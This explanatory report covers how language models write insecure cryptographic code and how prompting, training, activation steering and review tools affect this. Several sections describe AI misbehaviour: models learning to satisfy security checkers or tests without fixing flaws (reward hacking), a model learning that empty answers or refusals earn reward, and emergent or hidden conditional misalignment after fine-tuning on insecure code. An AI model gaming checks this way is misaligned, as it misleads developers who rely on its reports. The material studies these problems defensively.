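More detailed prompts don't always give better results. Deng and colleagues found that asking for production-ready code reduced demonstration flaws, but detailed technical instructions increased them. The secure wording in *CIPHER* barely lowered the overall flaw rate. Of the prompts Elsayed and colleagues tried, the chain-of-thought prompt produced the fewest programs that compiled. A short list of relevant decisions, with a reviewed example if one exists, is a reasonable compromise.

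A user can also ask for a test that exposes the likely mistake, such as one that encrypts the same file twice and checks that the salt and nonce change. If either repeats, the agent gets a specific failure of the kind that agents in the experiments usually fixed.

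## Training and steering models toward secure choices

Model developers could protect every user, not just those who write careful prompts, by changing the code a model writes by default. They could do this through training or by adjusting the model's internal computation as it generates code. Published methods have made the code from small open models somewhat more secure, but several also made the models worse at writing code that works.

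### Why ordinary training leaves these flaws in place

Models learn to write code largely from public repositories, and this training favors the most common continuation, whether or not it is secure. If most public examples of CBC encryption use a fixed IV, a model that predicts a fixed IV will match its training data more often than one that predicts a call to a CSPRNG.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, scanned 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code, with the static analyzer Semgrep. It flagged 4.98% of them. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or roughly 1% of all those scanned, had a security problem. Broken cryptographic algorithms such as MD5 were among the five most common security problems. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran Bandit on 113,811 public Python functions, and it flagged about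 6%, some of them for MD5 or hardcoded credentials.

These rates make the problem look small because most functions don't use cryptography. When someone asks a model to encrypt a file, the relevant figure is the share of insecure examples among functions that encrypt. In open-source Java projects, an analyzer flagged 64% of cryptographic uses as insecure.

A later stage of training often uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for one task, software gives each program i a reward r_i, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each reward with the others in its group:

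A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes eight encryption programs, each earning a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If six pass and two fail, each passing program gets an advantage (A) of +0.58 and each failing one gets −1.73. If three of the passing programs use a fixed nonce and the other three draw a fresh one, all six still get +0.58, so the reward doesn't favor the secure version. Training may even favor the fixed nonce, because a program that doesn't have to store and recover a nonce has fewer ways to fail.

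Other training methods that rely on tests alone have the same blind spot. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, trains the model to prefer a program that passes over one that fails.

Tests can even accept code that doesn't do its job. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the SWE-bench Pro V2 collection would accept a wrong solution. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model's developer guarded against this by running the tests in a separate environment and having another model check passing solutions for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Solutions judged to be successful hacks earned no reward. But a program that does its job with a hardcoded key isn't cheating on the tests, so a check for reward hacking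 would probably miss it.

### Filtering the training data

Improta and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, removing flawed examples from the training data. They fine-tuned the small model DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B twice, once on all 4.4 million functions and once without those that Semgrep had flagged or found syntactically wrong. Each version then wrote the same 551,641 functions. The share with a flagged problem was 5.85% for the first version and 2.16% for the second. Filtering had little effect on how often the code worked. The two versions solved 51% and 50% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. When the prompt asked for a hash of a vehicle listing's ID, the first version used MD5 and the second used SHA-256.

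Filtering reduced security findings less than it reduced findings overall, most of which concerned maintainability and coding style. The paper's totals imply that security findings fell 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760, while all findings fell 69%. The original model had already been trained on two trillion tokens that the researchers couldn't filter, which may explain why so many security problems remained. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* argues that insecure patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in its first stage of training.

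Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to select the functions to remove and to score the results. They checked 400 of its findings by hand and confirmed 97.75%, so false alarms were rare. That check couldn't reveal flaws that Semgrep missed. Such flaws would have stayed in the "clean" data and gone uncounted in the output.

Xia and Alalfi's filtering experiment adds little evidence. They trained two small models, one with the functions that Bandit had flagged and one without them, and tested both on five prompts. When asked to encrypt a string with a given key, both models wrote repeated parameter checks and no encryption. Even the sample solution printed beside that prompt is faulty. It creates a random key inside the function and never returns it, so nobody could decrypt the result.

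### Fine-tuning on secure and insecure pairs

Filtering removes bad examples from the training data but does not teach the model what was wrong with them. Another approach trains the model to favor repaired code over the vulnerable original, using pairs often taken from GitHub commits that fixed a flaw.

SVEN, which He and Vechev introduced in 2023, learns a prefix, a set of numbers that the model processes along with the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. SafeCoder changes the weights by mixing security examples into instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced SafeCoder, reports that about 90% of the generated code was secure across 60 test scenarios, around 30% better than without the method, with no loss of general ability.

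A later test was much less favorable. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied SafeCoder to three models that had already been instruction-tuned. The share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, rose from 26% to 35% for CodeLlama 7B but fell from 75% to 54% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and from 80% to 62% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Perhaps SafeCoder's general coding examples were better than CodeLlama's earlier training data but worse than the Qwen models' data.

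The security results depended on the scorer. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the share of secure programs rose from 62% to 68% on CyberSecEval, which uses a rule-based detector, but fell from 34% to 19% on CWEval, which runs the code. Nearly all the programs that CWEval counted as secure also worked, so much of the fall probably came from broken code.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from pairs. Given a prompt x, a preferred program y⁺ and a rejected program y⁻, training minimizes

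L = −log σ(β[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]), where r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a program, π_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In security training, y⁺ is the secure program and y⁻ is the insecure one.

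The formula depends only on the difference between the two programs' changes in log-probability. Suppose training cuts the probability of the secure program to a half of its original value and that of the insecure program to a tenth. The difference is log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61, so the loss falls even though the model has become less likely to write the secure program. The lost probability has to go to other programs, some of which may not work.

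This may partly explain the results for ProSec, a preference method that Wu and colleagues also tested. When they reproduced it on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the share of CyberSecEval programs counted as secure rose from 62% to 69%, but the functional score, which a model judge assigned, fell from 54% to 26%.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes a more targeted version. The model first learns to state the relevant security issue before writing secure code. Preference training then uses the known location of the difference between a secure program and an insecure one. This suits cryptographic flaws because the two programs may differ only in the line that creates the nonce.

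### Security checks in the reward

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write secure code by giving it a higher reward when a checker finds no flaw in its program. In *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), a model first learned security rules, such as using `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`, from worked examples. It then trained on rewards from several sources, including tests and Amazon's CodeGuru, a static analyzer with 131 documented Python detectors.

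At first, the model learned that an answer with no code always counted as "secure". Liu and colleagues then gave full reward only for answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 for refusals without code, because some requests were malicious. If the model would write secure code less than 80% of the time on a task, refusing still gives it a higher average reward on that task. The training also penalized refusals of harmless security questions, and they report that the finished model refused harmless requests less often than before.

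*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a functional score and a security score as its reward. A small pilot showed that code can pass a security scan without working. Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the programs, but only 5% passed even one test.

Wu and colleagues designed their own method, SecCoderX, to avoid this outcome. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and used its verdicts in the reward:

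reward = f + v + ℓ + vℓ(1 + a)

The format term f is 1 for code in a proper code block. The security term v is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term ℓ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original model's answer, and it drops to −2 for extreme changes. The last term, a, measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

A secure program of normal length with a = 0.8 scores 7.6, and an insecure one of the same length scores 2. An empty answer in a code block scores −3, so the model no longer gains by writing nothing. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, averaged over CyberSecEval and CWEval. The last column weights each secure program by how well it works.

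| Method | Functional score | Counted as secure | Secure, weighted by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3% | 47.6% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 40.4% | 43.7% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 37.2% | 48.3% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 56.3% | 54.0% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX kept almost all the working code, but its combined gain was only 3.4 points, probably in part because of its detector. On four test collections, about 41% of the detector's warnings were wrong, and it missed 19% of the flaws. It also receives the name of the weakness each task is likely to provoke, so a program written for a database task could contain a hardcoded key and still earn the full reward.

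### Learning to satisfy the checker

A model trained against a security checker can learn to pass the check without removing the flaw. For example, if the checker flags calls to Python's `random` module in code that creates login tokens, the model can pass by using the secure `secrets` module or by hashing the current time, which produces guessable tokens. If both versions also pass the tests, they earn the same reward.

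In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), Le, Jang and colleagues measured how far the reward can diverge from real security. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on rewards based half on unit tests and half on security. The security half came from a static analyzer, a learned scorer, their own system FALCON, or a pair of these. FALCON has a model write small attack scripts, runs them against the generated code and examines the recorded behavior. During training, a program lost security credit only if a fixed rule found a violation in that record.

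The table gives the share of programs that both worked and were secure in separate tests.

| Source of the security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned scorer (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyzer and learned scorer | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 52.0% | 77.3% |

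Every model's training reward rose steadily. For the 3B model trained with the static analyzer or the learned scorer, the separate test score eventually fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

The same thing happened without any training when GPT-5.4 mini revised its code over five rounds. When a model judge guided the revisions, the share of programs judged secure rose by 16 points, but hidden tests showed no improvement. With FALCON as the guide, the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 61% to 87%. With CodeQL, the gain was 6.7 points. In a separate check on cases with known answers, CodeQL caught only 34% of the insecure ones and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones.

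Running the code may help less with cryptographic flaws than with other flaws, because a single run rarely exposes a predictable key. FALCON's training reward gives full security credit when the attack scripts find nothing, so code with a predictable key could still receive full credit.

Tightening the test environment doesn't remove every shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that some arise from how a coding agent chooses to gather information during a task, so developers also need to monitor what the agent does.

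### CrypSteer

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights or the prompt. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu et al., October 2026) applies steering to cryptography with a method called CrypSteer.

The researchers began with pairs of programs that perform the same task but differ in one security decision. One program might create a key with `secrets.token_bytes(32)` while the other uses a fixed phrase. The pairs cover Java, TypeScript, C# and Python and ten kinds of misuse adapted from the earlier study of GPT-4's Java code. The researchers kept 300 original programs for each of the 40 combinations of language and misuse, or 12,000 in total. They wrote the pair for each original in four layouts, which varied whether the security setting was in a named variable and whether a helper function created it, for a total of 48,000 pairs.

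The method then works in four steps:

1. The model reads each program. At one chosen layer, the researchers average its activations, the numbers it computes for each token, into a single vector h̄.
2. They subtract the insecure program's vector from the secure one's. The result, h̄(secure) − h̄(insecure), is the repair vector. They average it over the four layouts.
3. They scale all repair vectors to the same length, because the average length for some combinations was 14 to 23 times that for others. They then look for one direction, v, that points the same way as the repairs in as many misuse categories as possible.
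4. While the model writes a new program, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at each step: h′ = h + ασv.

The direction v has length 1. The scale σ measures how widely the model's representations of programs spread around their average, and α sets the strength and sign of the steering. Most results use α = 1.

One direction might not work for all ten kinds of misuse, since lengthening a key and randomizing a salt are different edits. Within one language, the repair vectors for different kinds of misuse were nearly unrelated, with average cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 (0 means perpendicular). Vectors for the same kind of misuse in different languages were much more similar, with averages of 0.61 to 0.69. But the vectors also shared a weaker common component. In a separate check, the researchers found a direction from 70% of the original programs, and 89% to 98% of the remaining repairs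 pointed at least partly the same way.

The researchers tested five open models of 7 to 16 billion parameters on 200 new prompts, with 30 attempts per prompt. They counted a program as "valid" if it compiled or parsed and made the required calls in a connected sequence.

| Model | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
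| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 61.9% → 68.7% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

Across the five models, the share of output that was secure rose by between 5.28 and 15.00 percentage points, and the share that was both secure and valid rose by between 2.32 and 9.67 points. The smallest gain in secure and valid output, for Qwen2.5-Coder, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Doubling the strength made fewer programs valid and reduced the share that was both secure and valid in four of the five models.

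Steering in the opposite direction lowered the secure share to between 29% and 51%, which is good evidence that the direction affects the security choice itself. The method also worked on kinds of misuse that the researchers left out when computing the direction, with gains of 3.87 to 13.20 points, although they chose the layer and scale using the full set of programs.

The gains were smaller for random numbers than for keys and IVs. The table shows the share of secure programs before and after steering.

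| Model | Predictable keys | Predictable IVs in CBC | Predictable random output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 55.2% → 67.3% | 67.7% → 74.3% | 58.0% → 62.8% |
| CodeGemma | 17.5% → 25.0% | 28.7% → 39.2% | 62.3% → 65.0% |
| Qwen | 29.2% → 43.8% | 46.8% → 52.3% | 58.5% → 63.0% |
| Qwen-Coder | 54.0% → 57.8% | 67.8% → 71.3% | 63.8% → 65.5% |
| DeepSeek | 46.2% → 53.7% | 54.5% → 64.0% | 68.7% → 70.7% |

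Each figure comes from 600 programs. Even if the programs were independent, the difference between two shares would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so most of the models' gains for random output, taken individually, could be due to chance. All five models improved, which is somewhat stronger evidence. A direction computed only from the random-number pairs for each language made the results worse in all five models, so pooling different repairs seems to have helped.

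For Qwen-Coder, the share of programs that were both secure and valid fell for keys (47.3% to 45.8%) and IVs (47.0% to 44.0%). Hardcoded passwords remained common everywhere. Even with steering, 20% to 49% of the programs in that category were secure. The two categories about outdated hash functions supplied nearly a third of Llama's large overall gain.

A "secure" label covers only the misuse that the prompt targets. None of the ten categories covers nonce reuse, and the rules accept CBC encryption and as few as 1,000 iterations in key derivation. The researchers didn't run the programs to see whether they worked. In a trial review of 500 outputs, only 76 were suitable for reusable functional tests. The labels seem sound, since one researcher checked 600 outputs without seeing the automatic verdicts and agreed with 97% of the security labels.

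Steering takes fairly little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model, but it does require access to the activations. A company that hosts a model or anyone who runs an open one could use it, but a customer who only sends prompts could not. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the steering direction to make a model's code less secure.

### Wider effects of training on insecure code

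In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models on answers that contained vulnerable code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then also behaved harmfully on general prompts, most noticeably GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The harmful behavior included malicious advice and deception, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026).

Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts had requested for education, so the vulnerable code alone can't explain the effect. The model may have learned to give users harmful code without telling them, and carried that habit into other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as unresolved. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models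 trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations.

These experiments don't show that ordinary training on public code makes a model malicious, because only a small part of that code is insecure. The methods that train on pairs also differ from these experiments, because they teach the model to avoid insecure code. The danger is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of code without checking the code for flaws.

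Later training on harmless examples may hide the misalignment caused by insecure code without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when its instructions resembled the original coding data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight test questions were still misaligned. A developer who tested such a model only with everyday questions could miss the problem, which would be most likely to appear when people used the model to write code.

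Learning to game a checker may have similar effects. *Auditing Reward Hackability* cites research in which reward hacking learned in coding environments led to broader misalignment. Training against a weak security checker could therefore do harm beyond the flaws the checker misses if the model learns a general habit of cheating, rather than only a few coding patterns that the checker overlooks.

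## Reviewing generated code before release

Better prompts and training remove some of these flaws but not all of them, so a team still has to check its code before release. Each kind of check detects different mistakes. This Python function, which encrypts the title and body of a report, contains two:

```python
def seal(title, body):
    random.seed(int(time.time()))
    key = bytes(random.randint(0, 255) for _ in range(32))
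    nonce = secrets.token_bytes(12)
    box = AESGCM(key)
    sealed_title = box.encrypt(nonce, title, None)
    sealed_body = box.encrypt(nonce, body, None)
    return key, nonce, sealed_title, sealed_body
```

The key comes from a general-purpose generator seeded with the time in whole seconds. An attacker who knows the day the function ran has only 86,400 keys to try. The nonce comes from a secure source, but both `encrypt` calls use it with the same key. A test that encrypts and decrypts a report would still pass.

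### Pattern rules

Bandit parses Python code and checks each call against a list of risky function names. It would report `random.randint` here, but it would also report it in a dice game that doesn't need secure randomness. It would miss the reused nonce because it has no rule that compares the two `encrypt` calls.

Semgrep, another pattern matcher, lets users write rules that look like the code they want to find. A name that begins with a dollar sign stands for any expression, and three dots stand for any code in between. This pattern would match the nonce flaw in `seal`, because `$NONCE` has to stand for the same expression both times:

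```text
$A = $BOX.encrypt($NONCE, ...)
...
$B = $BOX.encrypt($NONCE, ...)
```

A team would probably have to write this rule itself. Elsayed and colleagues note that general-purpose analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL lack specialised rules for cryptographic misuse. The rule would need an exception for code that generates a new nonce between the two calls, and it would miss a second encryption in another function.

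### Following values through the code

Data-flow analysis traces where a value comes from and where it goes. CodeQL turns a program into a database and searches it for paths from a source to a sink. For weak randomness, the source is a general-purpose generator and the sink is a function that needs a secret value. In `seal`, the path runs from `randint` through `key` to `AESGCM`. A random number used for a dice roll normally doesn't reach such a sink, so CodeQL doesn't flag it.

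In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, Andersson and Monperrus (2026) ran four tools on 328 open-source projects written in Go, a language common in server software.

| Tool | How it looks for weak generators | Alerts | Median time per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosec | Compares calls with a list | 2,517 | 29 seconds |
| Snyk Code | Proprietary analysis | 17 | 16 seconds |
| CodeQL | Follows values to cryptographic functions | 14 | 219 seconds |
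| Gopher | Follows values | 0 | 63 seconds |

Nobody established which alerts were right, so the gap doesn't mean that Gosec raised 2,500 false alarms. CodeQL failed to analyse 27 of the projects and Gopher failed on 75. A query that follows values only to cryptographic functions can also miss a predictable login token that is never passed to one. A security plugin for the Caddy web server had a similar flaw because it used Go's general-purpose random number generator for the one-time values in its login process.

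If `seal` is translated into Go, CodeQL should report the key but may miss the reused nonce. The 14 classes of misuse that Andersson and Monperrus compiled from the four tools include fixed and predictable IVs, but not a fresh nonce used twice. Each path from the secure generator to an `encrypt` call looks correct, but the two paths wrongly start from the same draw. This is consistent with the Rust study, where CodeQL did not find the reused nonce.

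CryptoGuard is a similar tool for Java. It starts at a cryptographic call, traces back through every statement that could affect the arguments, and discards constants that don't affect security. Its rules cover insufficient randomness, so it should flag the key in a Java version of `seal`. Its listed categories don't include nonce reuse.

Even a good data-flow analysis depends on its list of bad values. CryptoGuard missed the obsolete DES cipher when its name was in lower case (`"des"`), which Java accepts. It rejected the weak cipher RC4 but allowed `ARCFOUR`, another name for the same cipher.

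### Rules for the order of calls

CogniCrypt's rules, written in a language called CrySL, describe correct uses of a Java library. The tool reports any other use, so it can catch mistakes that nobody thought to list.

A CrySL rule gives the permitted order of calls on an object. For a digital signature, the order is roughly:

```text
getInstance, initSign, update+, sign
```

The plus sign means one or more calls. The analyser follows each signature object through the program and reports a call that comes too early or a sequence that stops too soon. Wickert and colleagues describe a method that loads a private key and a message but never calls `sign`, so it produces no signature. In their random sample of alerts, 93 were technically correct. Of those, 21 concerned the order of calls, which a search for risky names can't detect. A plain text search would have found 25 of the 93.

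CrySL rules can also require that an input came from an approved source. A Java version of `seal` would take its key bytes from `java.util.Random`, which isn't approved for keys, so CogniCrypt should report them. The nonce would come from an approved source, and each encryption could follow the permitted order. Wickert and colleagues' list of vulnerabilities that CogniCrypt can detect includes fixed IVs in CBC mode but not repeated GCM nonces.

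Java might catch a repeated nonce when the program runs. Its standard GCM implementation throws an exception if a program initializes the same cipher object for encryption twice in a row with the same key and nonce. The check misses the reuse if the program creates a new cipher object for each message.

The rules can also be wrong. One CrySL rule misspelled OAEP, a secure padding scheme, as "OEAP", so CogniCrypt flagged programs that used the scheme correctly.

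### Secret scanners

Secret scanners search source files and their version history for passwords and keys. They recognise formats, such as the fixed prefix of a company's API keys, and suspicious variable names. Many also calculate the Shannon entropy of a string from how often each character appears in it.

The earlier example `ThisIsASecretKey` has an entropy of about 3.6 bits per character, so a scanner that reports strings above 4.5 bits would miss it. That scanner would miss every 16-character string, because a string of n characters can have at most log2(n) bits per character by this measure, and log2(16) is 4. A string needs at least 23 characters to exceed the threshold. Hexadecimal strings use only 16 different characters, so they can't exceed 4 bits at any length and need a lower threshold.

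Shannon entropy calculated from a string's character frequencies measures the variety of characters in the string, not how the string was chosen. The alphabet written out in order scores 4.7 bits per character, although it isn't random. Password strength meters overrate passwords written by language models for a related reason.

A secret scanner would not flag `seal`, because the function creates its key when it runs. The scanner would be useful if a developer copied one of those keys into a test file. It should run before the code leaves the developer's computer.

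### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read names, comments and surrounding code, so it may be able to tell whether a random value is for a login token or a dice roll. *Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Martin, 2024) compared GPT-4o-mini with three static analysers on 144 programs labelled as flawed and 37 labelled as safe from CryptoAPI-Bench, a collection of small Java programs. The table also includes a hypothetical reviewer that calls every program flawed.

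| Reviewer | Flawed programs found | Safe programs cleared | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 of 144 | 0 of 37 | 87.6% |
| CryptoGuard | 120 of 144 | 18 of 37 | 84.8% |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 of 144 | 9 of 37 | 79.3% |
| Snyk Code | 93 of 144 | 7 of 37 | 69.7% |
| Calls every program flawed | 144 of 144 | 0 of 37 | 88.6% |

The F1 score combines precision P, the share of alerts that are right, with recall R, the share of flaws found:

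F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score of the four tools, and Masood and Martin conclude that it outperformed the static analysers on this benchmark. But it didn't identify any of the safe programs as safe, and the imaginary reviewer, who reads no code, has a higher F1 score.

The problem is even clearer on the OWASP Benchmark, a larger Java collection. GPT-4o-mini and Snyk Code both flagged all 975 programs, of which 498 were safe. CryptoGuard found 437 of the 477 flawed programs and cleared 471 of the safe ones. Masood and Martin argue that recall matters most in security because a missed flaw can do more harm than a false alarm. That is reasonable when a tool can tell some safe programs from flawed ones, but a tool that flags everything doesn't help a developer choose what to fix.

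They suggest that the model treated general advice about good practice as evidence of a flaw. Their later paper, *Beyond Rules* (2025), adds Llama and Claude models and again ranks GPT-4o-mini ahead of the static analysers on CryptoAPI-Bench.

### Narrower questions and second looks

In *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024) found ways to make language models more reliable as code reviewers. They named six categories of misuse in the prompt instead of asking for any flaw. They also queried the model five times about each program, then showed it the code and its earlier answers and asked it to remove false alarms.

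On small test programs, GPT-4 with neither measure found 54% of the known flaws, and only 48% of its alerts were right. With both, it found 90% of the flaws, and 87% of its alerts were right. On code from Apache projects, the improved method found 85% of the flaws, and 94% of its alerts were right. However, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67% on longer programs of about 20 kilobytes.

The models' greatest advantage was judging what a random number was for. CryptoGuard and SpotBugs, another static analyser, flagged 14 harmless uses of `java.util.Random`. GPT-4 and Gemini dismissed such cases when nothing in the code suggested a security purpose, but still identified weak randomness where it affected security.

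Xia and colleagues then had GPT-4 scan cryptographic files from popular Java and Python projects on GitHub. They removed ten false alarms by hand and reported the rest to the developers. They count 63 real misuses, apparently the 66 reports in their table minus three that developers rejected. Of the 63, developers had accepted 46 and not yet answered 17. Developers accepted four of the six reports about weak randomness.

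These results show that a model can find real flaws in established software. They don't show how precise the model is on its own, because people filtered its output first, and they can't show how many flaws it missed.

### Giving the model the surrounding code

A model that sees only one function may not know where its key came from. Cho, Yu and Woo (2025), in *CRYPTBARA*, address this by combining static analysis with GPT-4o-mini. Their system, CryptBara, reviews Python code in four steps:

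1. It finds calls to 204 common cryptographic functions and classes.
2. It traces where their inputs come from, what happens to their results and which functions call them, including across function boundaries.
3. It gives the model the code, these connections and 11 rules for secure use.
4. It asks the model five times and takes the majority verdict.

On PyCryptoBench, a set of mostly short examples, CryptBara found 94 of 96 flawed files and wrongly flagged 7 of 540 safe ones, for an F1 score of 95.43%. The model found 65 of the flawed files when given the connections without the rules, compared with 70 when given neither and 89 when given only the rules. Tracing values therefore helped only when the model also had the rules.

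Cho and colleagues also collected 47 files from real projects, 26 of them flawed. On these files, CryptBara's F1 score fell to 84%, compared with 70.59% for Cryptolation, a static analyser for Python. Cryptolation found more of the key and randomness flaws (13 of 15, against 11 for CryptBara) but raised five false alarms to CryptBara's one. Cho and colleagues explain that these flaws were mostly simple, such as bad seeds, which fixed rules handle well.

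CryptBara should catch the key in `seal`, since its rules give seeding from the clock as an example of misuse. It could also catch the repeated nonce, because another rule requires a random IV for each use, but the paper doesn't report how often CryptBara found that mistake.

The rules could allow a bad fix because they give `random.seed(os.urandom(16))` as an example of safe seeding. A developer who changed only the seed in `seal` would satisfy the seeding rule but still draw the key from the Mersenne Twister. A separate rule forbids `random` for keys, so the model would have to apply both.

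All these detection tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much stronger, so the rates probably understate what a model reviewer can do now.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

Some benchmark labels are wrong or out of date. One program in CryptoAPI-Bench draws an ordinary random number and prints it, but is labeled as a misuse. Another uses 1,020 iterations to derive a key from a password and is labeled as safe, although the recommended number is now hundreds of times higher. Xia and colleagues also found 26 programs with real mistakes that the benchmark's designers hadn't intended, so a reviewer that correctly reported one of them could lose points.

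The original file names are also a problem because a language model can infer what to look for from a class name such as `LessThan1000IterationPBE`, while a static analyser ignores the name. Xia and colleagues replaced these names and removed unsuitable cases before their tests.

Benchmarks also contain far more flaws than most real code. Nearly half of the OWASP programs were flawed. CryptoGuard found 91.6% of the flawed programs and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the safe ones, so 94% of its alerts were correct. Suppose a company has 1,000 files, 20 of which contain a flaw. At the same rates, CryptoGuard would find about 18 of the flaws and raise about 53 false alarms, so reviewers would find a real flaw in only about a quarter of its alerts.

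Agreement between tools can help a team decide which alerts to read first. In the Go study, all four tools flagged the same line in only 1.3% of the flagged lines. Andersson and Monperrus checked five insecure-connection alerts that all four tools raised, and all five were correct. But agreement doesn't help with a flaw that none of the tools has a rule for, such as the nonce in `seal`.

### Correct alerts that don't matter

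A correct alert does not always call for a change. Wickert and colleagues reported 55 confirmed misuses to the projects concerned, without saying how important they thought each one was. Maintainers replied about 22, fixing one and considering 15 irrelevant, for example because the code only generated test data or never reached customers. Similarly, in the Go study, CodeQL, Gosec and Snyk Code all flagged five short keys that Gopher had missed, but four of these were in mock or example code.

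Maintainers can be wrong about their own software, and some have an incentive to dismiss reports of flaws that would take work to fix. But a team that receives many irrelevant alerts may start to ignore the important ones.

Developers sometimes agree that a flaw is real but leave it in place. In Xia and colleagues' study, developers accepted 46 misuses, of which they had fixed six and were working on 23. They left 11 because a fix could break existing users' software, and six because it would slow the program. One was a non-random IV in a popular commercial VPN.

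A model reviewer can too readily accept comments that justify insecure code. When GPT-4 reviewed its earlier alerts, it withdrew one about a hardcoded key because of a comment that the code was there for compatibility with another program. That comment was true, but in generated code the model that wrote the key may also have written the comment, so a reviewer shouldn't treat such a comment as evidence.

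### Whether a model overlooks its own mistakes

Suppose a model writes a flaw into 20% of its programs and a reviewer misses a quarter of the flaws. Then 5% of the programs reach release with a flaw. If the reviewer is the same model and misses three-quarters of its own flaws, 15% do. A second review by the same model could add little, because it may miss the same flaws again.

There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. All five models that Xia and colleagues tested wrongly flagged Java's standard key generator, and four wrongly flagged 128-bit AES keys as too weak. The models came from four companies, so switching to another company's model doesn't guarantee an independent review. But these were false alarms, and models that share false alarms may not miss the same flaws.

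*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Professional developers had used GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, to write Java code for secure connections and Google logins. The researchers then reopened 38 of the conversations and asked Copilot to review and improve the code according to security best practices.

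Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated connection protocol or didn't specify a version. It corrected 42% of the cases in which the program didn't check that it had reached the right server. It advised against storing the application's secret in the code but removed none of the stored secrets. It neither added nor mentioned three protections missing from the login process. These were also missing from all the code the developers had written with its help.

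This pattern could arise because the model overlooks its own omissions, or because these omissions are harder for any reviewer to notice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have two models write programs and have each model review both sets. If each model missed more flaws in its own programs than the other model missed in those same programs, that would be good evidence that models have particular trouble noticing their own mistakes. None of the studies described here ran that comparison for cryptographic code.

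The newer agents in the C and C++ study usually found the flaw when asked to review their own code. Using a different model for the review is an easy precaution, but how much it helps is unknown.

### How people judge code written with an assistant

The best-known user study is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave programming tasks to 47 people, most of them students. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model, and everyone could search the web. One task was to encrypt and decrypt text with a given key. Another was to sign a message with ECDSA, a signature method that needs a secret random number for each signature. An attacker who can predict that number can work out the signing key.

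| Result | With the assistant (33 people) | Without it (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption: secure | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Encryption: insecure | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
| Signing: secure | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| Signing: weak randomness as the only flaw | 20 (61%) | 9 (64%) |
| Signing: security unclear or no usable answer | 12 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

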